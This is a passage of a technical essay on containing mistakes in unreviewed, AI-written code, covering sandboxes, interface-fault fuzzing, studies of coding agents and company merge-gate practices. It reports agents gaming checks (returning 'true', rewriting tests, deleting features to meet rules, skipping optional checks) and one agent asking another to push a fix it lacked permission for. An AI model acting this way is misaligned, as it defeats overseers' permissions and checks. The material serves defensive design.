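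Companies that run strangers' code care more about start-up time, because they may have to create a new compartment when a request arrives. Brooker (2020), who worked on Amazon's system for this, says the traditional choice was between virtual machines, which are secure but have high overhead, and containers, which have less overhead but are less secure. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that Amazon built to avoid that choice, which leaves out most of what a general-purpose virtual machine offers. According to Lin's summary in *Paper Notes* (2026), each Firecracker virtual machine starts in about 125 milliseconds and uses about 3 MB of extra memory.

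*SnapFaaS*, a research poster, reports that cold starts with Firecracker take hundreds of milliseconds, probably because the customer's function also needs its language runtime and libraries loaded before it can respond. Many functions run for only a few hundred milliseconds, so starting one can take as long as running it.

Isolates start faster because the process around them is already running. Cloudflare says an isolate starts in under 5 milliseconds, while some containers take full seconds, and its documentation claims that isolates use a tenth of the memory at start-up. These are Cloudflare's figures for its own product, and they measure speed and memory, not how hard an isolate is to escape. They also matter little to the shop, which can start its discounts module once per release and leave it running.

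### Faults that cross the interface

Separating the memory of two components does not make the values they exchange safe. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) measured how exposed existing programs would be if split into separate components. It covered 25 popular programs, including the web server Nginx and the image editor ImageMagick, and 36 interfaces inside them, which gave 39 possible splits.

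They mostly tested the programs without splitting them. Their tool, ConfFuzz, ran each program whole and intercepted calls where the boundary would go. It altered the values passing through, as an attacker controlling one side might, for example by supplying an invalid memory address or a false length. A memory checker recorded any crash on the other side. ConfFuzz then repeated the crash with fewer and fewer alterations to find the smallest set that caused it.

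The tool recorded 15,371 crashes, which came from 629 distinct faults. Only 3 of the 39 splits had no faults. In more than three-quarters of the splits, the attacker could make the other side write to memory improperly, and in 66% of those write faults the attacker could choose the address.

An existing tool can move Ghostscript, a library with a history of serious flaws, out of ImageMagick and into its own process. But ImageMagick gives the library a function for reporting messages. The library supplies the text, its length and the address at which to store it, and ImageMagick copies the text there without checking. An attacker who controls Ghostscript can therefore write anything anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, even though the separation between the processes works as intended.

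The researchers also extracted secret keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Several earlier projects had protected such keys by isolating the functions that use them. One of these functions takes the addresses of the data to encrypt and the key. An attacker can pass the secret key's address as the data, along with a key they already know, and then decrypt the result.

The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of faults, so making an interface smaller did not reliably help. The data those functions passed mattered more. The Apache web server calls its plug-in for Markdown, a simple format for web text, through a single function, and that interface had 71 faults. The library that does the plug-in's actual work has an interface of four functions, and isolating the library at that interface produced 5.5 times fewer crashes. Apache passes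 the plug-in its whole record of a request, which has over 75 fields, most of them pointers to other data. The library does not receive that record. A team that only counts the functions in an interface can therefore badly misjudge how well it isolates a component.

The count of 629 comes from programs that nobody had adapted for the split. Most teams that divide a program would add at least some checks. However, 16 of the 39 splits came from proposals for 12 existing isolation frameworks, only two of which guarded against any faults of this kind. Nginx already divides itself into a master process and workers, and the researchers found a decade-old fault there that let a worker corrupt the master's memory, although only in a very restricted way. The true number may also be higher, because fuzzing, which feeds a program altered data until something breaks, misses some faults. The evidence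 comes largely from one circle of researchers, since Lefeuvre and Olivier worked on both this study and *SoK*.

ConfFuzz simulates an attacker who fully controls one component. Most unread changes contain ordinary mistakes, and these results don't show how often such a mistake would produce the precise bad value that crashes a neighbouring component. ConfFuzz also registers only crashes, so it would not detect a bug in discounts that gave every customer everything for free. To measure protection against ordinary bugs, researchers would have to put typical mistakes into a module and compare the damage with and without a boundary.

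Attacks and accidents sometimes expose the same fault. ConfFuzz found a flaw in the password-checking code of sudo, a program that lets users run commands with an administrator's powers. Anyone could have triggered it by typing a password shorter than eight characters.

### Designing the interface first

The usual response to these findings is to check every value that crosses a boundary, and to design the interface so that these checks are possible. Some values can't be checked in isolation. The cart can check that a discount is a number between zero and the price, but not that an arbitrary address points to the right customer record.

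Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend exchanging simple values and keeping each side's internal state out of the interface. The receiver should copy a value before checking it, because the other side could change a value in shared memory after it is checked and before it is used. Each side should manage its own memory. If calls must come in a certain order, the receiver should enforce that order.

The program should also check anything it receives before acting on it. Many of these recommendations require substantial redesign of existing software, which the researchers consider necessary. About 42% of the crashes required more than one altered value. Often a false error code sent the program into rarely used error-handling code, where a second bad value crashed it. The three splits without faults had a particularly simple design in which the main program sent data to a library for logging or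 storage and used nothing that came back.

RLBox copies some kinds of data and checks them automatically. For other data, the program won't compile until a programmer has written a check, and RLBox can't confirm that the check is right.

A bad value can also pass through a trusted component on its way to another. In the file-transfer program curl, an untrusted web library could crash the encryption library without calling it, because curl forwarded the corrupted data. The shop could have the same problem if discounts returned a label such as "Summer sale" for the cart to pass to web. A script in the label could then run in the customer's browser, so web has to treat the label as plain text even though it came from the cart.

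Agents could perhaps write these checks too. Hu, Sun and Olivier argue in *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* that language models are poorly suited to this on their own, because they were trained mostly on undivided programs and lack information about which side of an interface to distrust. Their system gives the model that information and an analysis of the fault. ConfFuzz then attacks the model's repair, and the system sends any new failure back to the model. The repair needs this testing because a partial repair can look complete. For instance, rejecting an empty address stops one crash but still lets other invalid addresses through. The work is at an early stage, and the researchers have validated it on a single sample fault. A check written this way would also belong to the trusted core, so somebody would still need to read it.

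### Code written by models

Recent designs apply the same boundaries to code that a language model has just written. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a web service that lets a model combine several operations in one request by sending a small program. The service runs each program in WebAssembly and gives it only one function for dealing with the outside, so every change to stored data has to go through that function. If a program fails halfway, the service can repair and rerun it, and the function returns the recorded results of changes already made instead of making them again. Without this, rerunning a program that crashed after charging a customer's card could charge the card twice.

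*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a container instead. Before running any code, the system scans it for uses of files, the network and the kernel, and blocks code that looks too risky unless a person approves it. The container limits the time and memory the code can use, and the system validates the result before passing it back. A cold start adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, which is tolerable when someone has just waited for a model to write the code, but too slow to repeat at every checkout.

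Cloudflare's product for the same purpose, Dynamic Workers, runs AI-written code in isolates. *Cloudflare Dynamic Workers* (2026), an independent blog post, puts start-up at a few milliseconds and memory at a few megabytes, compared with 3 seconds and 200 MB for a container in its example.

All three designs are for code that runs soon after a model writes it, often only once. An unread discounts module would serve customers for months. The same sandboxes could hold it, but a long-running module can accumulate faults, such as unreleased memory, that have little time to develop in a program that exits after one request.

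### Isolating the discounts module

Isolation is easier for the shop than for the programs in the ConfFuzz study, because the shop can design the interface before writing the module. The single call to discounts passes only items, a coupon code and an amount of money, none of which is a memory address.

The team could run discounts as a WebAssembly component inside the main program or as a separate service in a container. The two options would handle faults as follows.

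| What the faulty code does | WebAssembly component | Separate service in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Reads addresses from the accounts module's memory | Stopped | Stopped |
| Opens the file with the database password | Stopped, unless the team grants access to it | Stopped, if the team keeps the file out of the container |
| Sends customers' carts to an outside website | Stopped, unless the team grants network access | Stopped only if the team blocks outgoing connections |
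| Uses up the server's memory | Stopped, if the team sets a limit | Stopped, if the team sets a limit |
| Never returns an answer | The runtime can halt it after a time limit | The cart can stop waiting after a time limit |
| Gives every customer 20% off | Not stopped | Not stopped |

WebAssembly has the safer network default because the component has no access until somebody grants it, whereas containers commonly start with access that somebody has to remember to remove. An advantage of a separate service is that the team can move it to another server, where it can't slow the checkout by competing for the same processor.

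To estimate the delay that isolation adds, suppose that a checkout takes 200 milliseconds, including 0.2 milliseconds to calculate the discount. If the calculation runs 20% slower in WebAssembly, that adds 0.04 milliseconds. Allowing 1.6 microseconds each for the call and the reply brings the added time to about 0.043 milliseconds, or 0.02% of the checkout. For a separate service, assume that a message and its reply take half a millisecond within one data centre. That adds about 0.25%, and customers would not notice either delay.

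The estimate for WebAssembly assumes a language that compiles to it efficiently. A discounts module in Python would need a Python interpreter inside the sandbox, which would take more memory and could run much more slowly. *Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) avoids this by keeping libraries written in languages like Python on a server, where WebAssembly programs call them over a network. Communication took 11.39% of the total time for a library that checks the structure of data, and 2.25% for one that converts Markdown.

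The design of the interface can matter more than the choice of boundary. If the cart fetched the discount for each item separately, an order of 100 items would need 100 calls. With a separate service, those calls would add 50 milliseconds, a quarter of the original checkout time, whereas calls into a WebAssembly component would add about a third of a millisecond. Sending the whole list in one call avoids the repeated calls in both cases. A separate service also needs its own releases and monitoring, and it can fail while the rest of the shop is working, so the cart must still charge full price when no discount arrives within a second.

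## Studies of whether module boundaries keep changes local

In 1972 Parnas argued from one small program that well-chosen modules keep changes local. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in real software. Studies of code history cover years of ordinary work, but different people wrote the programs they compare, so something other than the boundaries may explain why changes spread further in some programs than in others. Experiments with coding agents can hold the agent and the task fixed, but hardly any vary the boundaries.

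### Evidence from code histories

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. The propagation cost, or the share of files that an average change could affect, was about 5% for Linux and about 17% for an early version of Mozilla. The comparison depended on choosing versions with a similar number of source files (TIM Review, 2009).

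Volunteers in many places wrote Linux, whereas a company had developed Mozilla before releasing its code. The gap between the two could come from how their developers were organised, since people who rarely meet may have to write code that divides easily into separate parts. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin tested this idea on pairs of similar products. In every pair, the more loosely organised group had produced the more modular program, and propagation cost differed by up to a factor of eight.

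The redesign of Mozilla is better evidence because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same program. After its developers reorganised the code to make it more modular, the propagation cost fell to about 3%, below that of Linux, so a team can evidently lower the figure on purpose. But propagation cost counts the paths along which a fault could spread, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer faults spread after the redesign.

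Other studies link tight coupling to problems that developers actually had. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by the same three researchers, followed one commercial program through its history. Tightly coupled components were harder to remove and kept gaining dependencies unrelated to new features. In *Technical Debt in Large Systems*, Sturtevant (2013) studied a software company and linked differences in architectural complexity to threefold differences in defect density and drops of up to half in developer productivity. However, the files at the centre of a program's dependencies often do its most demanding work, so some of their defects would probably have occurred under any architecture.

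Companies often split a backend into microservices, small services that teams should be able to change and release independently. Researchers check this by counting how often one commit (a saved set of edits) changes two services. *On the Empirical Evidence of Microservice Logical Coupling. A Registered Report* (2023) describes an earlier rule that treated two services as coupled once they had changed together more than five times. That rule doesn't account for how many commits the project has had, and two services still count as coupled after a team has separated them. The report proposes a measure that tracks coupling over time, but it is a study plan and gives no rate for how often services change together.

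Any such rate would include joint changes that are usually harmless, such as upgrading a shared library in every service. Joint changes are also weak evidence of how much damage a change can do. If every new type of coupon requires edits to discounts, cart and web, the shop's changes are not local, but a database permission can still stop all three modules from accessing customer accounts.

### Agents that maintain code over many rounds

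*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, is a benchmark for long-term software maintenance. It has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task has a starting version of a project and a later target version, separated by an average of 233 days and 71 commits of real development.

In each round, one agent studies the tests that the code still fails and writes down up to five requirements. A second agent edits the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests and starts another round, up to a maximum of 20. If the code passes *n* tests after a round, the original passed *n*₀ and the target version passes *n*\*, the score for that round is

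(*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀) if *n* is at least *n*₀, and (*n* − *n*₀) / *n*₀ otherwise.

Suppose the original passes 80 tests and the target passes 100. Code that passes 90 scores 0.5, and code that passes 60 scores −0.25. The overall score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, so an agent loses more if its early shortcuts cause trouble later.

The figure most relevant to containment is the share of tasks in which an agent never broke a previously passing test. For most of the 20 models this share was below a quarter, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded half. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same provider, with larger gains among those released in 2026, so the breakage rates may already be out of date.

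These rates also overstate what would reach customers. The benchmark's instructions forbade both agents from running the tests themselves, and no check rejected changes that broke them. A merge gate, an automatic check that a change must pass before merging, would have caught those failures. Chen and colleagues did not vary how the projects were divided into modules, so the benchmark can't show whether better boundaries would have prevented the breakages.

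*LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on large systems, though it mainly measured whether they finished the work. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks, and the average was 3.4%.

The best evidence on how agents' changes affect later changes comes from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five coding systems, each with the same two recent models, on 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. For every change after the first, the agent attempted the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. The percentages below are the share of tasks in which the agent completed the new change and all tests of earlier changes also passed.

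| State of the agent's own earlier code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks together | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

An agent's own earlier code was as good a starting point as the developers' code, provided it worked. If the earlier code was faulty, the agent almost never repaired it and did worse on the new task. In one case, an agent was working on a program that reads lists of code changes, and its code split the input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed, though it had succeeded when starting from the developers' version.

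Many of these failures were earlier tasks that the agent had never completed, and in 28% of them it had produced no valid change. The agents also never saw the tests used to judge their work. A team that had such tests and required every change to pass them would have kept out most of this faulty code. Pan and colleagues also found no clear link between the number of other parts that depended on the earlier change and trouble in the next task. But only 36 tasks in that comparison failed on the agent's code and succeeded on the developers' code, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

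In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted functions from existing projects and had agents write them again, keeping only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted a further task on both this code and the human original. In most comparisons they did worse on the agent-written code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The usual measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code validated input and handled errors explained it better.

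The results conflict on whether code that passes its tests can still cause problems later, and the studies used different models and tasks. Patel and colleagues' explanation describes a plausible fault in the shop. Suppose the old discounts module returned zero for an expired coupon and the new one reports an error. If no test uses an expired coupon, the new module passes, and the cart fails when a customer enters one. An interface therefore has to specify how the module handles bad input as well as good.

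### Whether agents follow architecture rules

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a small task-management service with seven components. Under the rules, services could not call each other or access each other's data, and had to communicate through an event bus, which passes messages to the services subscribed to them. Across 90 trials, Canedo gave the models the same rules in five formats, from ordinary prose to typed interfaces in code.

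The format made little difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an automatic check found ten violations across three trials that used prose and none across three that used typed interfaces. In three further trials, Sonnet received the list of features without any architecture. It built working programs, but with shared storage and no event bus.

The automatic check found no violations in those three programs either. It mostly examined imports, and a program can share data without a forbidden import. In 11 of the 90 trials, the check found no violations but a language model acting as judge scored the code 5 out of 10 or lower for following the rules. Some programs had sent calls between services through the router, the component that receives requests, and others had passed one service to another at startup. However, the judge once gave full marks to a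 program with a forbidden import, and a second model's scores for following the rules agreed only weakly with the judge's.

One requirement gave every model a reason to break the rules. A notification about a new comment had to reach the person assigned to the task, but the comment service was not allowed to query the task service for that person's name. In the best programs, the router supplied it. The shop would face the same problem if it offered a discount on a customer's first order, which only the accounts module can identify. An agent has a reason to bypass the interface if it doesn't supply that fact.

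Rules can also make it harder for an agent to produce working code. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) added structural requirements to backend tasks while keeping the required interface fixed. Canedo gives the average performance loss as 30 percentage points across 80 tasks and seven models.

In existing code, architecture rules are often unwritten. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Some of the defects broke architecture rules, for example by making a data module import code that handles web requests. Agents reviewing the changes without help repaired these violations in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. When a checker gave them the location of the violation and what the repair should achieve, they succeeded in 35 to 45 runs. They repaired defects visible in the code itself in at least 14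 of 15 runs without the checker's help.

Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents couldn't compile code or run tests, and those working alone also lacked many of the rules, because only four of the ten projects supplied instruction files. The study is therefore better evidence of how poorly agents infer rules than of whether they obey rules they are given.

More surprisingly, the largest model, working alone, removed the defect in 44 of 125 runs by deleting a file that the pull request had added or by undoing the change. In the shop example, an agent told that discounts may not read the accounts table could comply by deleting the first-order discount. A merge gate that only checks for violations would pass that change, so the gate also has to test that the feature still works.

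Agents follow clear written rules about small matters. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted the existing code on points such as whether to store money in whole cents. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice. They made the better choice every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with an outdated one. A team that relies on a rules file has to keep it current, because an error in it can spread to every change that nobody reads.

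Rules about which parts may depend on each other are harder to judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) covers 109 open-source projects and reports accuracy above 90% for the best models, with weaker results where a decision involved several modules or context outside the code. Such rules can be checked automatically when they concern dependencies. *ContextCov* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to add a function for tidying file paths to the code editor VS Code. The function belongs in the editor's lowest layer, but an agent focused on its task may put it elsewhere. The resulting breach can be detected from a map of the imports, but a rule about what a module is for still needs a judge.

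### Whether modular code makes agents break less

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports an experiment in which models tidied up code that a quality score called CodeHealth had rated as healthy or unhealthy. The researchers counted how often the result failed its tests. For five medium-sized models, the risk of breaking the code was about 15% to 30% lower when it was healthy. Claude Sonnet failed on 13% of healthy code and 16% of unhealthy code, a difference that could be due to chance. When Claude worked as an agent, about 5% of changes broke something. These results are only indirect evidence about module boundaries, because CodeHealth measures how easy code is to work on, and healthy code can still have access to every table in the database.

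*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports on 404 bugs that each required edits in several places. The best of four agents repaired 93% of them and the worst 27%, and two introduced more test failures than they removed. Success fell sharply as the edits became more scattered. This fits the idea that keeping a decision in one module helps, but scattered bugs may be harder for other reasons.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a study of agents that build whole programs, shows how local edits cause failures elsewhere in the program. Typically, an agent added an error check to code that every input passes through, and the check rejected valid inputs that other features needed. Runs that divided the work among several agents had 15 such breakages. In 14, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none of those tests used an input that the new check rejected. One further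 loss occurred at a module interface that no agent was responsible for.

A direct test would need two versions of a program with the same features and tests but different boundaries. For the shop, these would be the original single program and a version with enforced interfaces between its modules. The same agents would make the same long series of changes to both, and researchers would count failures outside the module each change was meant to affect. They would also need to plant ordinary mistakes, as in a test of isolation, because boundaries might limit the damage from each mistake without reducing the number agents make. None of the agent studies above made this comparison, so the case that boundaries contain agents' mistakes rests on the theory and on measurements of isolation.

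### Whether larger context windows make small modules unnecessary

Small modules help people partly because nobody can keep a large program in mind. On one view, a language model doesn't need them if the whole codebase fits in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and extra boundaries only give it more interfaces to get wrong.

Experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues support part of this view. Agents used a fact equally well whether it was next to the edit or 128,000 characters away. At 40 characters a line, that is about 3,200 lines of code, more than many small projects contain but far less than a large backend. In another test, agents followed sixteen rules stated at the start while working through as many as 96 unrelated tasks. Splitting a tightly connected job between agents seemed to lower the success rate. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 attempts when it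 divided the work and in 3 of 3 when one agent did everything, though these samples are too small to establish much.

Other results support keeping irrelevant code away from the agent. When the researchers added useless code to the files that needed editing, Claude's success rate fell from 2 of 3 attempts to 1 of 6, and Codex's from 2 of 3 to 2 of 6. Adding extra documents that the agents could ignore did not cause a similar drop. These groups were also small.

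Hiding a fact that the agent needs is worse. When every required fact was missing, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight trials, while Codex never did and confidently wrote incorrect code. If only the payments module records whether discounts apply before tax, an agent that can read only the discounts module may guess. The rule has to be in the interface, or the agent has to be able to read the payments module.

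A model that has read all of the shop's code may make fewer mistakes, but its reading has no effect on what the finished discounts module can do on the server, including whether it can change payments data. Suppose seeing all the code cuts the share of harmful changes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400, and the team then merges four times as many changes. The shop gets as many harmful changes as before, and without boundaries each of them can still reach every customer's address.

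A boundary can limit damage even if the module inside it is large. The shop could combine web and cart, which an agent often needs to edit together, and still not give the discounts module a database password. Larger context windows weaken the case for dividing code just to make it easier to read, but not the case for keeping code away from data it doesn't need.

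## How companies that merge unread code enforce boundaries

Several companies already merge changes that nobody has read, and some have published how they do it. They rely heavily on build-time checks, which examine a change's code before it runs, usually when an agent opens a pull request. These checks don't slow the finished program, and an agent can correct a violation straight away. But they examine only the code, so they can't restrain a program once it is running.

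### Rules about imports

The shop might decide that its discounts module must never use the database. Bazel, a build tool from Google, can check this rule. Each part of the codebase has a file that lists the other parts it uses, and Bazel builds that part without access to anything else. The accounts module's file can also use a setting called visibility to list which modules may depend on accounts.

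These lists name only direct dependencies, but Phoebe's *Enforcing Architecture in an Agent-Driven Codebase* describes an extra rule that also covers indirect ones. Phoebe, which makes scheduling software, doesn't want the service that runs its automated phone calls to depend on the database, so that the two can grow separately. Its engineers had first written their own tool to scan imports, but it handled indirect dependencies poorly and fell out of date as the code changed. Phoebe says one developer did most of the move to Bazel in under two weeks.

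A rule in the same style for the shop would look like this:

```
dependency_enforcement_test(
    name = "discounts_stays_out_of_the_database",
    target = ":discounts",
    forbidden = ["//shop/accounts", "//shop/database"],
)
```

Suppose an agent is adding the discount on first orders and imports a shared helper called order_history to check for earlier ones. The new discounts code never mentions the database, but the helper uses it. Before any of the code runs, the rule follows the chain and rejects the change, printing the path:

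discounts → order_history → database

The path shows the agent which import to remove. It would be better for the cart to send the discounts code a yes or no along with the list of items. That changes the interface, so a person should review the change.

The rule would miss another way of getting the same fact. Suppose the web module serves an internal page where support staff look up a customer's orders, and the page accepts any request from the shop's own server. The agent could make the discounts module fetch that page using the language's built-in web functions. The module would still pass every import rule, because it depends on no forbidden module, but it could read any customer's order history. A run-time limit would prevent this, such as running the module as a WebAssembly component with no network access.

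Congdon, an engineer whose team maintains internal tools for other programmers, found similar shortcuts in an audit. Other teams' code, much of it AI-generated, was using interfaces that Congdon's team had never meant to offer. People had mostly not used those interfaces because they didn't know about them, but an agent can find them by reading the whole codebase. The code that used them worked, but it relied on details that the owners expected to change.

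ArchUnit lets Java programmers write import rules as ordinary tests, and InfoQ's *Working with Code Assistants* suggests using it to forbid AI-generated modules from importing the database package. In Ruby on Rails, code can usually refer to a class anywhere without an import line, so Shopify's tool Packwerk checks for references to classes in other packages instead of imports. Packwerk can also record existing violations and reject only new ones, which helps teams with old code adopt it.

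Some teams write custom linters, small programs that check code against a particular rule. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product that depends on them. From August 2025, the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of it, including the tests and documentation. OpenAI reports that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, from a team of three engineers that later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI staff had used it. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

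OpenAI's team divided the code for each business area into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. Shared services such as login and feature flags enter through a single interface. Linters and structural tests reject code that breaks these rules. The team wrote repair instructions into the linters' error messages, which go straight to the agent that broke the rule.

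Codex wrote those linters too. Unless somebody read them, the trusted core of this product is also unread code. Lopopolo gives no rate of defects or outages, and the team lets few checks block a merge because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This policy is easier to defend for an internal trial than for a shop that takes card payments.

### Owners, fixed interfaces and contract tests

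An agent that can't satisfy an import rule may instead edit the few lines that define it. Phoebe considers this manageable because a loosened rule stands out in code review. But Congdon found that some interfaces in the audit had been private until one edit to Bazel's visibility settings opened them. A reviewer who doesn't know the codebase well can easily overlook such an edit in a large pull request, and code review can't catch it at all if nobody reads the pull request.

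A team can protect these files by giving them named owners. On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file lists who owns each part of the codebase, and a setting on the main branch blocks changes to those parts until an owner approves them. The shop would assign owners to its trusted core, its import rules and the CODEOWNERS file itself. Requiring a separate pull request for changes to protected files saves the owner from having to find one altered line among two thousand.

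An InfoQ article recommends a stricter separation, with the rules and shared interfaces in a separate repository that agents can read but not change. Its author, who was building software for internet-connected devices, calls the fixed part a skeleton. A person defines a general class whose `run` method checks the user's login, records errors and then calls `_execute`, which is the only part the agent writes.

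The article claims that the AI then can't bypass the security checks. This claim is too strong for Python, the language of its examples, because a Python class can replace any method it inherits, including `run`. The team would need a linter to forbid that. The skeleton also checks each message between the device and the server against a fixed list of formats, and shuts the program down if a message doesn't fit. Without this check, Claude kept changing the format in one part of the system and not in the others. The shop can charge full price instead.

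A team also needs to notice when an interface has changed. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes how the open-source project Akka.NET lists every call that outside code can make and compares the list with a stored copy. In the shop, the comparison would fail if an agent added a second such call to the discounts module. If the stored copy is a protected file, only its owner can accept the new interface.

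The comparison shows that the calls have the same form, but not that they still return what the cart needs. Contract tests partly check this. The cart's developers write down requests the cart sends to discounts and the answers it relies on, and the merge gate runs these examples against every new version of discounts.

| The cart sends | The answer must be |
|---|---|
| A £40 order and a valid 10% coupon | £4 |
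| A £40 order and an expired coupon | £0, not an error |
| A £40 order and a code that doesn't exist | £0, not an error |
| An empty cart and a valid coupon | £0 |

The second example would catch a new version that reports an error instead. But contract tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down. A module could pass all four and still take 90% off orders above £1,000.

### Keeping checks out of the author's control

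StrongDM went further than OpenAI and banned human code review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), who co-founded StrongDM's AI team, describes what happened when the team relied on ordinary tests. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true". If the test is in the codebase, the agent can also rewrite it to match the code.

The team wrote "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often stored them outside the codebase. It uses a language model to judge what share of the test runs would probably satisfy a user. The software had to work with services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team built imitations of them. It says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations.

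*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) is an outsider's account of the three-person team, which Willison visited in October 2025. The team's software managed users' permissions across several services, and Willison writes that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. He also reports that the team checked its imitations of real services by requiring them to work with the popular client libraries that programmers use to call those services, so each library acted as a contract test.

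McCarthy gives no defect figures either. An average satisfaction score can hide the failures that matter most for containment. If one run in a thousand shows a customer somebody else's address, the score can still be 99.9%. A team that worries about the worst case needs a separate rule that blocks the release if there is a single leak.

Checks also have to be compulsory. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, argues from experience that agents skip any check they have to choose to run, and that more forceful instructions don't change this. A merge gate on the server that holds the main codebase runs on every pull request, provided the agent's account doesn't have permission to switch it off, whereas a check on a programmer's machine runs only if somebody has installed it.

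Meiklejohn adds that a compulsory check is still useless if it tests the wrong thing, because an agent can meet every formal requirement with code that doesn't work. The shop's gate should therefore confirm that the right files are present and also complete a purchase in a test copy of the shop. The engineers on duty need a way to restore the previous version in an emergency without waiting for the gate.

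An agent may also get round its own limits by asking another agent for help. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives an example in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. One agent investigated faults but had no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that the boundary should depend on what an agent can access and do, not on its instructions.

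### Sending risky changes to a person

Most companies that have published their methods still have people read some changes. These companies sort pull requests by risk and let software approve the safer ones.

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, enforces boundaries. More than a dozen AI reviewers each check a pull request for one kind of problem, such as a database change that could lock a table or a fault that could show one customer's data to another. Each finding gets a severity and a confidence score. Ordinary code then turns the findings into a verdict without using a model. A policy file also lists the parts of each codebase that need human review whatever the AI reviewers find, including login, encryption, secrets, and anything that affects who can approve later changes.

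An AI system proposed the list for each codebase, and people then checked it, removing some entries and adding others. The policy file has named owners, and the reviewing system can't edit it. If an agent wrote the change, a person must still press the merge button.

North argues that the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A twelve-line edit that adds an index to a huge table can stop the service, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may be harmless. Rewind's system declines only changes above roughly 10,000 lines, because no reviewer can follow that much. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a stricter system that refuses large changes and requires engineers to break them up, since small ones are easier to check and undo. The two companies are partly solving different problems. Size affects whether a reviewer will find a fault, but the harm it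 can do depends on the change's reach.

Stark, of the software company Ona, lists the changes that a person reviews there, including those to interface definitions, database structure, build settings, login and audit logs. Most of these parts define a boundary or help enforce one, so the list comes close to describing the trusted core.

At Vercel, a web-hosting company, a language model decides which changes are risky. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that the model marks 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of those affecting security as high risk, so it lets roughly one in thirteen such changes through as low risk. As a backstop, Vercel always requires a person to review changes to files with named owners and changes to 100 or more files.

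The companies supplied all the figures below themselves.

| Company | Approved with no human reviewer | What the system won't approve alone | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases | Large or broad changes | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Rewind | About 40%, over two weeks | Changes to protected parts; changes above about 10,000 lines | No reverts or incidents |
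| Vercel | 58% in its largest codebase | High-risk changes; files with owners; 100 or more files | None of 671 reverted |

Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that AI approved 500 changes at Customer.io with no production incidents, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

A count of zero incidents is limited evidence of safety. If one such change in 500 caused an incident on average, 500 changes would still produce none about 37% of the time. Rewind's figures cover one week when its system only observed and one when it could approve changes, and many of those changes were routine version updates.

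For comparison, people at Vercel reviewed 513 low-risk changes, two of which were later reverted. At that rate, 671 changes would produce no reverts about 7% of the time by chance. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to send for review, so they may have picked the ones that worried them. Phamous and colleagues claim only that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is a fair reading of the data.

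Intercom reports that its engineers undid 0.53% of backend changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by people. These figures compare who wrote the changes, not who reviewed them, and people may well have kept the harder work for themselves. Intercom also says that human reviewers had approved all the product changes that caused past outages. But if people approved every change in those years, that would be true however good their reviews were. In a better example of human error, a person at Vercel approved a change to web redirects that the company's model had marked as high risk, and the change caused an incident.

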